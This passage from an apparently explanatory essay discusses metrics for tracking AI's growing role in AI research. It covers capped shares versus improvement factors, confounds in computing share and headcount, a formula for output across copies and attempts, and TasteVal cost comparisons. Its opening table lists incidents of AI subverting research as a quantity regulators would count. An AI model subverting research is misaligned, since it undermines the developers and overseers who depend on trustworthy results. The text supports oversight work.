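| Incidents in which AI subverts research | open-ended count |
| Number of researchers and differences in their performance | count with a minimum of zero; differences can keep growing |
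| Computing used for each activity | capped shares |
| Computing as a share of research spending | capped share |
| Actions AI may take, and the approval they need | a list |

The computing that better methods save can be reported as a percentage, which, like autoflation on the Remote Labor Index, can't exceed 100%, or as an improvement factor, which has no limit. Chan and colleagues define the measure as a percentage but give a twofold improvement as their example. The factor is better for tracking large gains. Neither version measures the best performance AI can reach. As Chan and colleagues point out, the computing needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the highest score stayed at 75%.

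Capped shares suit much of what Chan and colleagues want to know. For example, a regulator should hear if the time researchers spend reviewing AI's work falls to zero, which is the lowest it can go. But two companies that had handed all their research to AI would have similar shares even if one advanced ten times as fast as the other, so regulators would also need a rate of progress to tell them apart.

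Several of the measures can change for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. A company that spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on staff has a computing share of 90%. If chip prices double and it buys the same number of chips, the share rises to about 95%. Headcount is also hard to interpret, because people may become more valuable just before AI can replace them, so companies may hire more of them. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure is reliable and recommend looking for combinations. For example, a rise in defects is more worrying when AI also has a larger part in major decisions.

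### Skill, speed, copies and money

None of these quantities measures intelligence by itself. For a set of similar problems, the output of a group of AI systems is roughly

$$\text{results per day} = \text{copies} \times \text{attempts per copy per day} \times \text{share of attempts that succeed}$$

Very different systems can have the same output:

| System | Copies | Attempts per copy per day | Attempts that succeed | Results per day |
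|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| F | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| G | 100 | 1 | 10% | 10 |

E's owner has more money for chips, F is faster, and G is better at the problems. If the problems are so hard that E and F never succeed, their output is zero however many copies they run, while G may still solve some. Output on very hard problems is therefore better evidence of skill than output on easy ones. It still doesn't measure skill alone, because a weak system with a tiny chance of solving a problem can solve it with enough attempts and a reliable way to check them.

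Some decisions depend on the combined effect of intelligence and resources. A government preparing for AI-designed weapons should care how many dangerous designs could appear in a year, whether they come from one brilliant system or a million mediocre ones. A software company choosing a model wants the most useful work for its budget. But testing whether a new system is more intelligent than the last one requires giving both the same resources.

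Such comparisons depend on which resources are held equal. TasteVal fixes the computing time for experiments but doesn't limit how much the AI thinks between them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though that gain could be due to chance, and its total cost rose by 53%. Some of what TasteVal counts as taste may therefore come from spending more on thinking. Holding budgets equal would change the comparison again, since an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI could do significantly better with as large a budget as the experts had.
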